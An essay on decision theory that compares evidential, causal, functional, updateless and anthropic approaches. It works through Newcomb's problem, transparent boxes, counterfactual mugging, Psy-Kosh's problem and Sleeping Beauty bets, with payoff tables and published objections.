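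The predictor can be much less accurate than this. With accuracy q, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, so one-boxing is better if q is above 0.5005. The formula for counterfactual mugging, 1/2 + c/(2b), gives the same threshold when the cost c is $1,000 and the prize b is $1,000,000.

Both tables describe the problem correctly, and in both, the column determines the result of each choice. They differ in what stays fixed when the agent considers a different choice. A two-boxer objects to the second table because the contents are already settled, so if the box is full, switching from one box to two would make a correct forecast wrong. A one-boxer objects to the first table because agents that take both boxes rarely find the million.

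In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment also sets out an argument for two-boxing that doesn't start from a table. If the agent knew what was in the opaque box, it would take both boxes, whatever the contents. Since it already knows what it would do with that information, it should take both now.

### What each theory holds fixed

To compare its options, an agent has to imagine a world in which it does something else. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat three decision theories as different ways of building that world:

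| Theory | What the agent alters | What changes as a result | Contents of the opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Its information, by supposing it learns what it does | Everything the act is evidence about | Vary with the choice |
| Causal | The act itself | Whatever the act causes | Stay fixed |
| Functional | The output of its decision procedure | Whatever depends on that output | Vary with the choice |

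An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges each choice by how good the news would be if it learned that it had made that choice. Learning that it had one-boxed would be strong evidence that the box is full, so the agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, and it one-boxes.

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers what its act would cause. In Fusco's formal version of the rule, if the agent is certain that a state S is causally independent of its acts, then supposing any act A leaves the probability of S unchanged, so P_A(S) = P(S). In Newcomb's problem, this means p stays fixed, so the agent two-boxes.

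David Lewis's account, which Kment explains, gives the easiest way to picture the causal agent's alternative world. To find out what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, we look at the worlds where it does so that are most like the actual one. These match the actual world until shortly before the act and then diverge. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what the agent does, so the divergence requires a small violation of those laws. The forecast and the filling of the box come before the divergence, so they are the same in both worlds.

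An agent that follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. The predictor forecasts that output, so the forecast would change too, and the agent one-boxes for $990,000 instead of $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to imagine the agent's choice changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same, but they don't think any signal travels back in time. The theory is closely related to UDT, and in the version they prefer, the agent compares whole policies. They leave open how to reason about the logically impossible case in which a fixed procedure gives an output that it doesn't in fact give.

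Evidential and functional agents one-box for different reasons, and they can choose differently if the predictor uses another method. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a predictor that only checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. The gene doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure, so the functional agent takes both boxes. A simple evidential agent still one-boxes, because leaving the $1,000 is good evidence that it lacks the gene.

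An agent that follows the evidence can also lose money. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a homeowner may have termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But the letter has no effect on the termites. If the probability of termites is t, a policy of paying costs 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, while a policy of refusing costs only 1,000,000t.

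An evidential agent that chose its policy under its prior would also refuse, because before the letter arrives, a willingness to pay is no evidence about termites. So the mistake comes from combining evidential reasoning with updating. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* distinguishes how an agent imagines acting otherwise from whether it evaluates its options before or after updating.

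Holding the past fixed can be expensive as well, even without a predictor. Kment discusses a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent is certain that the world is deterministic, and the bet concerns whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, settled that it would not raise its arm:

| | Settled that it won't | Not settled that it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
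| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising the arm is better by $9 in each column, so an agent that holds the past fixed raises it. But an agent that raises its arm is sure to be in the right-hand column, where it loses $1, while one that keeps its arm down is sure to win $1.

Kment's answer combines the evidential and causal theories. The agent should assess each option assuming that the facts the agent can't causally affect leave that option possible. This gives the evidential figures for Newcomb's problem if the agent is certain that those facts settle its choice, and the causal figures if the agent is certain that they don't.

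One consequence is that the values of one-boxing and two-boxing jump suddenly when the agent becomes certain that the past settled its choice. Suppose the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If it believes its eventual choice had a 99.99% chance given the past, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If it believes the past settled the choice completely, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that the probabilities the agent should use jump in the same way. That explains where the jump comes from, but it's still hard to see why the last hundredth of a percent should matter so much.

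### Two runs in one world

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link between the agent and the predictor with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both show 7336, though neither causes the other to show it. The predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so the agent and the model are also two runs of one computation. A slightly inaccurate model weakens the link but doesn't remove it. The same logical dependence links the forecast on heads to the agent's answer on tails in counterfactual mugging.

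David Lewis showed in 1979 that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason alike. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The amounts are the same as in the full-or-empty table, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "box full".

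*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) studies players who predict each other correctly in every possible world. This leaves $1,000,000 and $1,000 as the only possible results for the twins and for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Fourny contrasts this approach with the Nash equilibrium, which holds the other player's move fixed, just as causal decision theory holds the contents of the box fixed.

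A single world contains two runs of the agent's decision procedure, and both affect how much money the agent gets. The predictor's run determines whether $1,000,000 goes into the opaque box, and the agent's own run determines whether it takes the $1,000 from the clear one. These amounts add up, and they pass the test for separability. The two possible totals when the runs match, $1,000,000 and $1,000, sum to $1,001,000, as do the two possible totals when they differ, $1,001,000 and $0.

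The predictor's run and the agent's own run take the same input and, if the predictor's model of the agent is accurate, give the same output. One choice therefore determines both, so the agent can't one-box in the predictor's run and two-box in its own, as it would if it could choose separately. By one-boxing, it gives up $1,000 in its own run to gain $1,000,000 through the predictor's run.

Counterfactual mugging has the same two runs, but they affect the agent's money in different worlds:

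| | Predictor's run brings in | Agent's own run costs |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000, in the same world |
| Counterfactual mugging | $10,000 if the coin lands heads | $100 if the coin lands tails |

This is why someone can one-box and still refuse to pay on tails. A one-boxer has to recognize the logical dependence but doesn't have to care about any other world, because it gives up the $1,000 and normally collects the million in the actual world. An agent that pays on tails has to recognize the dependence and also care about another world.

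Yudkowsky and Soares compare a causal agent that imagines choosing otherwise to someone who imagines a working calculator showing 3159 for a sum that still equals 7336. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when causal theorists ask what would happen if the agent one-boxed, they suppose that its decision procedure also outputs one-boxing. On this reading, the imagined world merely contains a wrong prediction, which a 99% accurate predictor sometimes makes. The calculator comparison is therefore stronger against a causal agent that knows its predictor is perfect.

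### When both boxes are transparent

In a version by Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts in the million if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees the million.

An agent that updates on seeing the full box rules out the worlds where it is empty. Taking both boxes then gives $1,001,000 and taking one gives $1,000,000, so the agent takes both. Causal and evidential agents agree on this, because once they see what is in the box, their choice is no longer evidence about it. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so these agents usually find the box empty.

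A policy has to say what to do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the four policies are worth:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

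An agent following the best policy gets the million 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, and the agent takes the $1,000.

The agent's response to a full box matters even in worlds where it never sees one. In those worlds, the predictor still works out what the agent would do on seeing the million, and leaves the box empty if the agent would take both boxes. An updating agent that sees the million treats its response as mattering only in worlds where the box is full. When a functional agent considers taking both boxes, it imagines that its procedure for responding to a full box has that output, and so imagines a world in which it probably sees an empty box.

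An evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold. If it couldn't see the contents, it would face the original problem, where it one-boxes and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold it expects $11,000. A functional agent has no reason to pay, because seeing the million doesn't change what it does.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, one-boxing here is equivalent to paying the driver in their version of Parfit's hitchhiker, where the traveller pays $1,000 after a rescue worth $1,000,000. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the two stories are told. Both problems are all-upside, unlike counterfactual mugging.

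The transparent version also exposes a weakness in the argument from the better-informed self, which assumes that an agent that knew the contents would take both boxes. A functional agent that sees a million leaves the $1,000, so someone who doubts that two-boxing is rational in the transparent version has no reason to accept the assumption.

### The same answers from both models

If preferences are separable, these answers are the same whether the worlds exclude each other or coexist. If the forecast is right in worlds with a total weight of 0.99 and wrong in worlds with a total weight of 0.01, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 in both models. This sum is a weighted average if the worlds exclude each other and a weighted total if they coexist.

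The models also agree when the agent divides the worlds by what the box contains and holds the contents fixed. Two-boxing then yields $1,000 more than one-boxing in both models. A two-boxer therefore becomes a one-boxer by letting the contents vary with the choice, not by switching from an exclusive model to a coexisting one.

With transparent boxes, an agent that sees the million and models the worlds as coexisting still counts the worlds where the box is empty. If it recognizes the logical dependence, it gets the figures in the policy table. An agent that models the worlds as mutually exclusive also gets those figures if it is updateless, but not if it updates.

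The models can disagree if preferences aren't separable. In the original problem, the agent described earlier, which cares only about its balance in whichever world leaves it poorer, takes both boxes even though it accepts that the forecast depends on its choice. One-boxing would leave it with nothing in the world where the forecast is wrong, while two-boxing leaves it with at least $1,000 in both worlds. If the boxes are transparent, the agent is indifferent between always taking the $1,000 and taking it only when the other box is empty, because either policy leaves it with $1,000 in the poorer world.

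### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz thinks an agent that can see the million should obviously take both boxes, because doing so is certain to leave it $1,000 richer than taking just one. The reason the money is there doesn't change what the agent can now get. Schwarz makes the same point about someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Functional decision theory may recommend refusing, because people known to refuse are rarely blackmailed. But, as Schwarz puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," since this person is already being blackmailed.

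Schwarz grants that this won't convince the other side, and that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. The objection is more useful against the claim that functional agents do better. If both kinds of agent see a million dollars, the causal agent leaves with $1,001,000 and the functional agent with $1,000,000. The functional agent is ahead only if the comparison includes how likely each was to see the million. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should consider that likelihood, but not that it settles what the agent should do once it is in front of the boxes.

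According to Schwarz, even the engineer could instead build a causal agent that cares about its twin, and so cooperates with it, or one with a strong sense of pride, which refuses blackmail. Such an agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Newcomb's problem hardly ever arises.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal and evidential agents would bind themselves to one-box in the transparent version if warned in advance. An agent that predictably acts as though it had bound itself gets the same benefit without the warning. They also point out that agents who are tempted to take both boxes when they see a full one will find it empty 99 times in 100. A reader commenting on Schwarz's post went further, arguing that a causal agent facing a perfect predictor never sees the million. Schwarz answered that the examples assume a predictor that can err. The causal agent's advantage is then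 real, but it depends on the predictor having misjudged that agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They call this problem unfair because the payoff in a fair problem depends only on what agents do in that problem, though they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist could call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, since the result depends on what is in a box, which the agent can't control. In a later post, Schwarz also rejects the assumption that being a one-boxer makes a difference only in Newcomb problems. This seems a good objection to the claim that one-boxers do better in general, but it doesn't affect the calculation for an agent whose prior contains only the problem described.

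Another of Schwarz's examples tests how far logical dependence extends. Someone is deciding whether to have children. Having them would make the person miserable, but they would rather be miserable than not exist. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, they probably wouldn't exist. It therefore recommends having them, which gives the person a worse life than someone using causal decision theory would have. A commenter objected in 2022 that the father's existence didn't depend on his own choice, so the two can't have faced the same problem. Schwarz replied that the person needs only a reason to believe they did, and asked for a proper application of the theory to the case. That requires a rule for deciding when two decisions count as outputs of the same procedure.

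The philosopher Will MacAskill has posed a higher-stakes problem called Bomb. In the version in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an agent can pay $100 to go right, which is always safe, or go left for free. The predictor put a bomb on the left only if it predicted that the agent would go right, and it errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent learns from a note that there is a bomb on the left. A functional agent goes left anyway. Under the prior, that policy saves $100 and carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, so it is better for any agent that values its life at less than $10²⁶.

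*Pragmatic FDT* defends the policy by comparing the predictor to an extortionist who attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company that never pays usually avoids attack, but it suffers the full loss if the extortionist misjudges it. The post treats that loss as a consequence of following a good policy, not as a sign that the agent is irrational. It concludes that critics judge the decision in one branch while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct. A reader commented that the two sides are answering different questions, so a rational policy can include irrational decisions. Schwarz could agree with most of that, but Demski could not, having argued in *Coherent Care* that the policy and the action do not raise separate questions.

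*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* concedes more to the critics by proposing that functional decision theorists stop calling such choices rational and instead describe the agent as keeping a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to bind itself to do. Its author doesn't think this framing is ultimately right, but expects it to make the recommendations easier to accept. The framing works well for an agent that committed before the predictor examined it. It helps less with an agent that follows causal decision theory and first hears of the idea when the boxes are already in front of it, because that agent would commit only for future predictions.

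## Replacing a counterfactual world with a copy of the agent

An agent that pays on tails gives up money for the sake of a world it knows did not happen. Some writers have tried to make this less strange by changing the problem so that the heads world contains a real copy of the agent, facing the same question. Even an agent that updates might then have an ordinary reason to pay. This helps only if the changed problem is equivalent to the original.

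A chain of rewordings posted on LessWrong in July 2026 uses smaller stakes, with a payment of $1 and a prize of $5. Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = $2.

### A simulated agent on heads

If the coin lands heads, the predictor has to find out what the agent would have done on tails. Suppose it simulates the agent, tells the simulation that the coin landed tails, and asks it for the dollar. If the simulation agrees, the predictor pays the original agent $5.

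An agent that hears "tails" can no longer conclude that the coin landed tails. It is the original if the coin landed tails and the simulation if the coin landed heads. One agent hears "tails" in either case, so hearing it is no evidence about the coin, and the chance of heads is still 1/2. Agreeing costs the original $1 on tails and brings it $5 on heads, so it is worth $2 on average to an agent that cares about the original. This agent can update on everything it has seen and still agree. It doesn't need to recognize a logical dependence, because the simulation's answer causes the payment.

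The chances of being the simulation and of being the real agent don't have to be equal. With Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000, an agent that gives probability s to being the simulation should pay if s is above 1/101, because 10,000s is then more than 100(1 − s). *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies the same argument to transparent boxes. An agent that sees the million may be the predictor's simulation, in which case leaving the $1,000 behind causes the real box to be full. Since a full box multiplies the final payoff by 1,000, even a small chance of being the simulation is enough to justify leaving the $1,000.

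The rewording changes nothing for someone choosing a policy before the toss, because the policies, weights and amounts of money stay the same. But if the agent has already heard "tails", the rewording adds two assumptions.

One assumption is that the predictor runs something that can't tell it is a simulation, but a predictor might do much less. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* describes Omicron, a predictor weaker than Omega, which can't predict most of what a person will do but can predict whether they will one-box. Someone who feels the wind on their face can be fairly sure that they aren't inside Omicron's calculation. Fallenstein suggests that a predictor could even rely on what a person has written online. An agent facing such a predictor knows it is the original, so the argument that depends on its not knowing this fails. The *Notes* still count Omicron as running the person's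 decision algorithm, but that brings back the logical dependence that the simulation was supposed to replace.

The other assumption is that the simulation cares about the original. An agent that cares only about itself loses $1 by agreeing if it is the original and gains nothing if it is the simulation. Agreeing is therefore worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −$0.50, so it refuses. According to the 2026 argument, a simulation need not care about the original, but a rational agent would rewrite itself so that identical versions of it cared about each other. An agent with advance notice would do so, but that case was never in dispute. Someone who used to refuse on the grounds that the heads world doesn't matter can now refuse on the grounds that the original doesn't matter, though this is harder to defend because the original exists and the simulation remembers being it.

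### Asking more copies on tails

Hearing the request rules out heads in counterfactual mugging, but it gives no evidence about the coin in the version with the simulation. The next rewording gradually restores that evidence.

Ten identical copies share a bank account. The predictor tosses its coin, then gives green marbles to nine copies on tails and to one on heads. It offers every copy with a green marble a deal that costs the account $1 if the coin landed tails and adds $5 if it landed heads. The money changes hands only once, however many copies accept. The copies with green marbles think alike and see the same thing, so they all give the same answer.

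Accepting is still worth $2 under the prior. But a copy is nine times as likely to get a green marble on tails as on heads. If a copy that sees green updates on it, it gives tails a probability of 0.9, values the deal at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −$0.40, and refuses. Selfishness can't explain this refusal, because all the copies share one account.

The number of copies can be anything from two upwards. With n copies, of whom n − 1 get green marbles on tails and one does on heads, an updating copy values the deal at (6 − n)/n dollars:

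| Copies | Chance of tails, given a green marble | Value under the prior | Value after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | $2 | $2 |
| 6 | 0.83 | $2 | $0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | $2 | −$0.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 | $2 | −$0.94 |

As n grows, the last column approaches −$1, the value an updating agent assigns to paying in the $1 and $5 version of counterfactual mugging. In this sense, counterfactual mugging is the limit of the series. Someone who would accept the deal with 100 copies but refuses to pay the predictor has to explain what changes at the limit.

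With any finite number of copies, somebody holds a green marble and gives an answer when the coin lands heads. At the limit nobody does, so the predictor has to work out what a copy would have said. Someone who thinks an answer can matter only if somebody actually gives it could therefore accept every deal in the table and still refuse to pay in the original problem. An agent that cares only about whichever world leaves it poorer still refuses in every row.

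### Psy-Kosh's problem

The ten-copy deal is a close relative of an older puzzle, named after the forum user Psy-Kosh. In the version in *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people who want to raise money for a charity sit in separate rooms. A coin toss determines how many of them are "deciders". On heads there is one, picked at random, and on tails there are nine. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". The charity receives:

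| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Mixed | Impossible | $0 |

If they agree on a plan beforehand, "yea" is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $550 and "nay" is worth $700, so they should plan to say "nay". A person who then learns that they are a decider gives tails a probability of 0.9, so "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, which is more than $700. Saying "nay" gives up $300 on tails to gain $600 on heads, so it corresponds to accepting the predictor's deal.

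Psy-Kosh's problem involves ten separate people and no copies. It was a response to a puzzle by Yudkowsky that did involve copies, which appears in the thread *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*. In Yudkowsky's puzzle, someone makes 20 copies of an agent. If a fair coin lands heads, 18 of them wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and if it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. If everyone in a green room agrees, each person in a green room gets $1 and each person in a red room loses $3. Before the experiment, a plan to agree is worth 0.5 × (18 − 6) + 0.5 × (2 − 54) = −$20. An agent that wakes in a green room and updates gives heads a probability of 0.9, which makes agreeing worth +$5.60.

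The conflict remains when the prize is a single sum, so it doesn't come from the agent double-counting the money that goes to its copies in green rooms, as Yudkowsky first suspected. For an agent that wants only paperclips, a bet that creates one on heads and destroys three on tails has an expected value of −1 paperclip beforehand and +0.6 after the agent wakes in a green room.

Psy-Kosh's reply replaced the copies with 20 people drawing marbles from a bucket that contains either 18 green and 2 red or 2 green and 18 red. The colour of a marble is ordinary evidence about the bucket, and the same conflict still arises. So the conflict doesn't come from copying or from reasoning from one's own existence.

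Many readers of *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* blamed the $910 on what the decider assumes about the others. We can check this by holding the other nine people's answers fixed. If they would all say "yea", a decider who says "yea" expects $910, while one who says "nay" spoils the vote on tails and expects 0.1 × 700 = $70. "Yea" is better by $840. Before the toss, the person's plan to say "yea" is worth $550 and a plan to be the only one saying "nay" is worth $130. The difference is $420, half of $840, because each person has an even chance of becoming a decider. With the others' answers fixed, updating only rescales the comparison, as it did for the walker with the umbrella.

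If the others would all say "nay", a decider should say "nay" too. "Everyone says yea" and "everyone says nay" are therefore both stable, whether or not the deciders update. Updating goes wrong when a decider also treats their own answer as settling everyone else's. The probability of tails has already risen to 0.9 because there are nine deciders if the coin lands tails, and each of the nine then counts the whole donation as the result of their own answer.

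Yudkowsky reports that Nick Bostrom, in conversation, suggested dividing up the responsibility as a remedy. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww". On tails, each of the nine deciders takes credit for a ninth of the donation. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140, so "nay" wins in the same proportion as before. This always works if the deciders answer alike, because updating multiplies the weight of each world by the number of deciders in it and sharing the credit divides by the same number. The method therefore seems a roundabout way to do the prior calculation.

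We can also imagine that the experimenter picks one decider at random and counts only that person's answer, which changes nothing if everyone answers alike. A particular person's answer then counts with probability 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 on tails and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on heads. Someone who assumes that their own answer counts should therefore think heads and tails equally likely.

### A million people and a million copies

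In *SUDT*, Fallenstein builds both kinds of puzzle from the mugging that introduced the theory. The coin in that mugging has a rare side, with a probability of 1/1,000, and a common side.

In the version with people, the predictor puts a million people in separate rooms. It asks all of them to name a side if the coin lands on the rare side, but only one, chosen at random, if it lands on the common side. The world survives only if every answer matches the coin. The probability of survival is 999/1,000 if everyone plans to say "common" and 1/1,000 if everyone plans to say "rare". But if the coin lands on the common side, each person has only a one-in-a-million chance of being asked, so someone who is asked and updates on that will put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the rare side. If they also expect everyone else to reason as they do, they will say "rare".

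Fallenstein calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging". In counterfactual mugging, the agent's observation rules out the world that benefits from its choice, but here it only makes such worlds very improbable.

In the version with copies, the predictor makes a million copies of one agent. They all wake in green rooms if the coin lands on its rare side, but if it lands on its common side, only one does and the rest wake in red rooms. The predictor questions only those in green rooms. In SUDT's terms, this problem is identical to the mugging with the same coin, because both have two worlds, one situation in which the agent chooses, two policies, and the same outcomes. SUDT's description of a problem includes what each policy leads to in each world, but not whether anyone in that world ever sees a green room. For an agent that follows SUDT, replacing a counterfactual world with a copy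 therefore changes nothing, whatever one assumes about who exists where.

### Agents that nobody runs

Someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging will say that this is what's wrong with SUDT. If the coin lands heads, nobody is told that it landed tails, so it's strange to count the answer of someone who is told that.

Fallenstein's reply uses the idea of an "l-zombie" (short for logical philosophical zombie), a possible person whose thoughts no brain or computer ever runs. The computation for this person's thoughts still has a definite output, and if somebody ran it, the person would say "I have experiences, so I must exist". Fallenstein accepts every agent reasoning this way about what to believe. Only the unrun agents would be wrong, and they never have the thought, so everyone who has it is right.

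When there is a predictor, an agent's decision can matter even if nobody runs the agent. If the coin landed heads, the agent that hears "tails" is an l-zombie, a computation that nobody runs, but the predictor's payment still depends on what that agent would say. The computation is the same whether or not anybody runs it, so the agent can't infer from its own existence which way the coin landed. If agents ignore the worlds where nobody runs them, the l-zombies ignore those worlds too, and real people lose money as a result.

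This argument changed Fallenstein's mind about a harder case. The predictor says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Nobody who grew up under a blue sky ever had a reason to commit to paying, since they always knew how the coin landed. Fallenstein concluded in 2010 that they should refuse, but later came to think that they should pay, because under a green sky the blue-sky people would be l-zombies and the predictor's forecast of their choice would still have affected what happened.

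Some readers objected that an agent has to run before it can produce an answer, and that working out a program's output amounts to running it. Others replied that pi has a googolth digit although nobody has calculated it. The objection may support paying more than refusing. If a good forecast always involves running the agent, then a simulated agent already exists when the coin lands heads, and the rewording that put one there added nothing. But neither position gives the agent a reason to care who gets the money.

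### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Sleeping Beauty is the standard test of how updating works when an agent has copies. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" think that when she wakes she should still give heads a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" think she should give it 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings happens on heads.

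In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) imagines someone offering Sleeping Beauty a coupon each time she wakes, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys at price x, she makes on average 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x pounds. So if she wants as much money as possible, before the experiment she would want to buy at any price below £2/3, or about 67p.

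What she will pay on waking depends on her probability for heads and on whether she counts both purchases on tails:

| Probability of heads on waking | Counts only the present purchase | Counts both purchases on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50p | 67p |
| 1/3 | 67p | 80p |

An evidential decision theorist counts both purchases, because buying now is evidence that she also buys on the other day, while a causal decision theorist counts only the present purchase. So the causal thirder and the evidential halfer both follow the plan Beauty would have made on Sunday. The evidential thirder makes the same mistake as the decider who expects $910. She buys at 75p and loses 12.5p on average.

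The table assumes she wants the highest average sum of money. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) instead has her maximize the growth rate of her wealth, and finds that her bets before and after waking are then consistent. Each bet multiplies her wealth by some factor, so the logarithm of her final wealth is a sum with one term for every bet. If she can bet on tails at even odds each time she wakes, she should stake a third of her wealth, the same fraction as someone who gives tails a probability of 2/3 in a single bet.

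The evidential halfer's success depends on Beauty seeing the same thing every time she wakes. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) gives a case where she doesn't. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.) In this case, Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens and can see the colour of her room. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

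On Sunday she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin lands "opposite". If she takes every bet, she loses 2 whichever way the coins land.

Halfers and thirders should agree about the probabilities. Three of the four possible results include exactly one white room, and the second coin lands "opposite" in two of those three, so the probability of "opposite" in a white room is 2/3. A causal agent declines the second bet because it costs 24 and has an expected return of 22. An evidential agent reasons that if it accepts in a white room, it would also accept in a black one. It therefore expects to gain 18 if the coin lands "opposite" and lose 24 if it lands "grey", which averages 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. So it accepts the second bet, having already taken Sunday's.

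Conitzer traces the error to the worlds the agent has ruled out. Seeing white rules out the world with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, which is the only world where accepting in a black room loses money. The agent therefore counts its black-room self's winnings but not that self's losses. Under the prior, accepting in both colours of room is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, so an updateless agent rejects the bet. This is good evidence that an agent that treats its copies' choices as linked to its own shouldn't also update. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends doing both. A commenter on that post replies that agents who expect their later selves to update, or to favour their own position in the world, will often have reason to rewrite themselves so that they do neither.

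None of this shows which probability Beauty should believe. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2017) proves that in "additive" games a causal thirder always gets the highest expected payout, as judged beforehand, and a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. But Conitzer warns that strange choices in other games may have causes unrelated to the agent's beliefs. Psy-Kosh's problem is an example, since nine deciders together produce a single donation.

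### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, the agent's stated preferences, and the links between the copies' decisions. It does not use the probability of being a particular copy. A "linking" is a restriction on which joint decisions are possible, such as "we will both give the same answer". It is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For identical copies, the belief that they will give the same answer is self-confirming, but the belief that they will give opposite answers is not, because they will still give the same one. An agent that follows the theory adopts any self-confirming linking with others who would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility given that linking.

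Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of UDT. Its main result is that the price Beauty should pay for the coupon depends on what she wants:

| Beauty's preferences | Value of buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total money, or money for a cause | 1 − 1.5x | 67p |
| Average money per copy | 0.5 − x | 50p |
| Selfish, values only her own body | 0.5 − 0.75x | 67p |
| Selfish, but on heads values whichever copy exists | 0.5 − x | 50p |

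The selfish rows are easiest to follow if a machine creates the agents. On tails it makes two identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads it makes one of them at random. If Beauty values only her own body, she ignores Snow White's loss on the coupon in the world where Snow White alone exists. If she thinks of herself as anyone with her mind, she counts that loss as her own. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is harder to define than altruism once copies are involved.

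If Beauty has average preferences over herself, her copies and m other people, the most she will pay is (2 + 2m)/(4 + 3m) pounds. That is 50p if there is nobody else, about 65p if there are ten others, and almost 67p if the population is large. So she looks like a halfer when she is alone and like a thirder when there are many other people, although her beliefs about the coin don't affect either price.

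For the selfish rows, Armstrong needs a principle that agents with the same linked options and the same utilities should choose alike. A causal decision theorist could reject this principle. Armstrong answers that selfish agents would all gain if everyone followed it, which makes it something like a deal.

When applied to the simulated agent on heads, the theory no longer uses the probability that the agent is the simulation. If the linking has both versions agree to the predictor's request, the original gains $2 on average and the simulation loses nothing, so the linking suits the original without harming the simulation, even if neither cares about the other. If the simulation lost something by answering, the two would have to bargain, and Armstrong leaves open how agents should divide the gains.

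### Caring less about worlds without oneself

An agent's preferences can also restore the refusal. One reader of *SUDT* objected that Fallenstein had allowed only two outcomes, a saved world and a destroyed one, and proposed four: saved with me in it, destroyed with me in it, saved without me, and destroyed without me. An agent that gives the last two the same utility doesn't care what happens in worlds it doesn't occupy. It can follow SUDT exactly and still choose as an updating agent would.

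Fallenstein accepted this, because SUDT takes an agent's utilities as given, but had two reasons for not wanting such utilities. One was personal. Fallenstein imagined being an l-zombie whose choices affected the real world, and found that those choices would still matter. The other was that the rewritten utilities lead to bad decisions when a choice determines whether the agent is there to make it.

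Suppose a predictor may offer someone a button that costs $1 to press and does nothing else. It makes the offer only if humanity is flourishing and it predicted that the person would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that they wouldn't. An agent that counts only the worlds where it gets the offer compares having $1 less in a world where humanity flourishes with keeping the $1 in a world where humanity has died out, so it presses the button and wastes $1. The evidential agent that paid after receiving the termite letter made the same kind of mistake.

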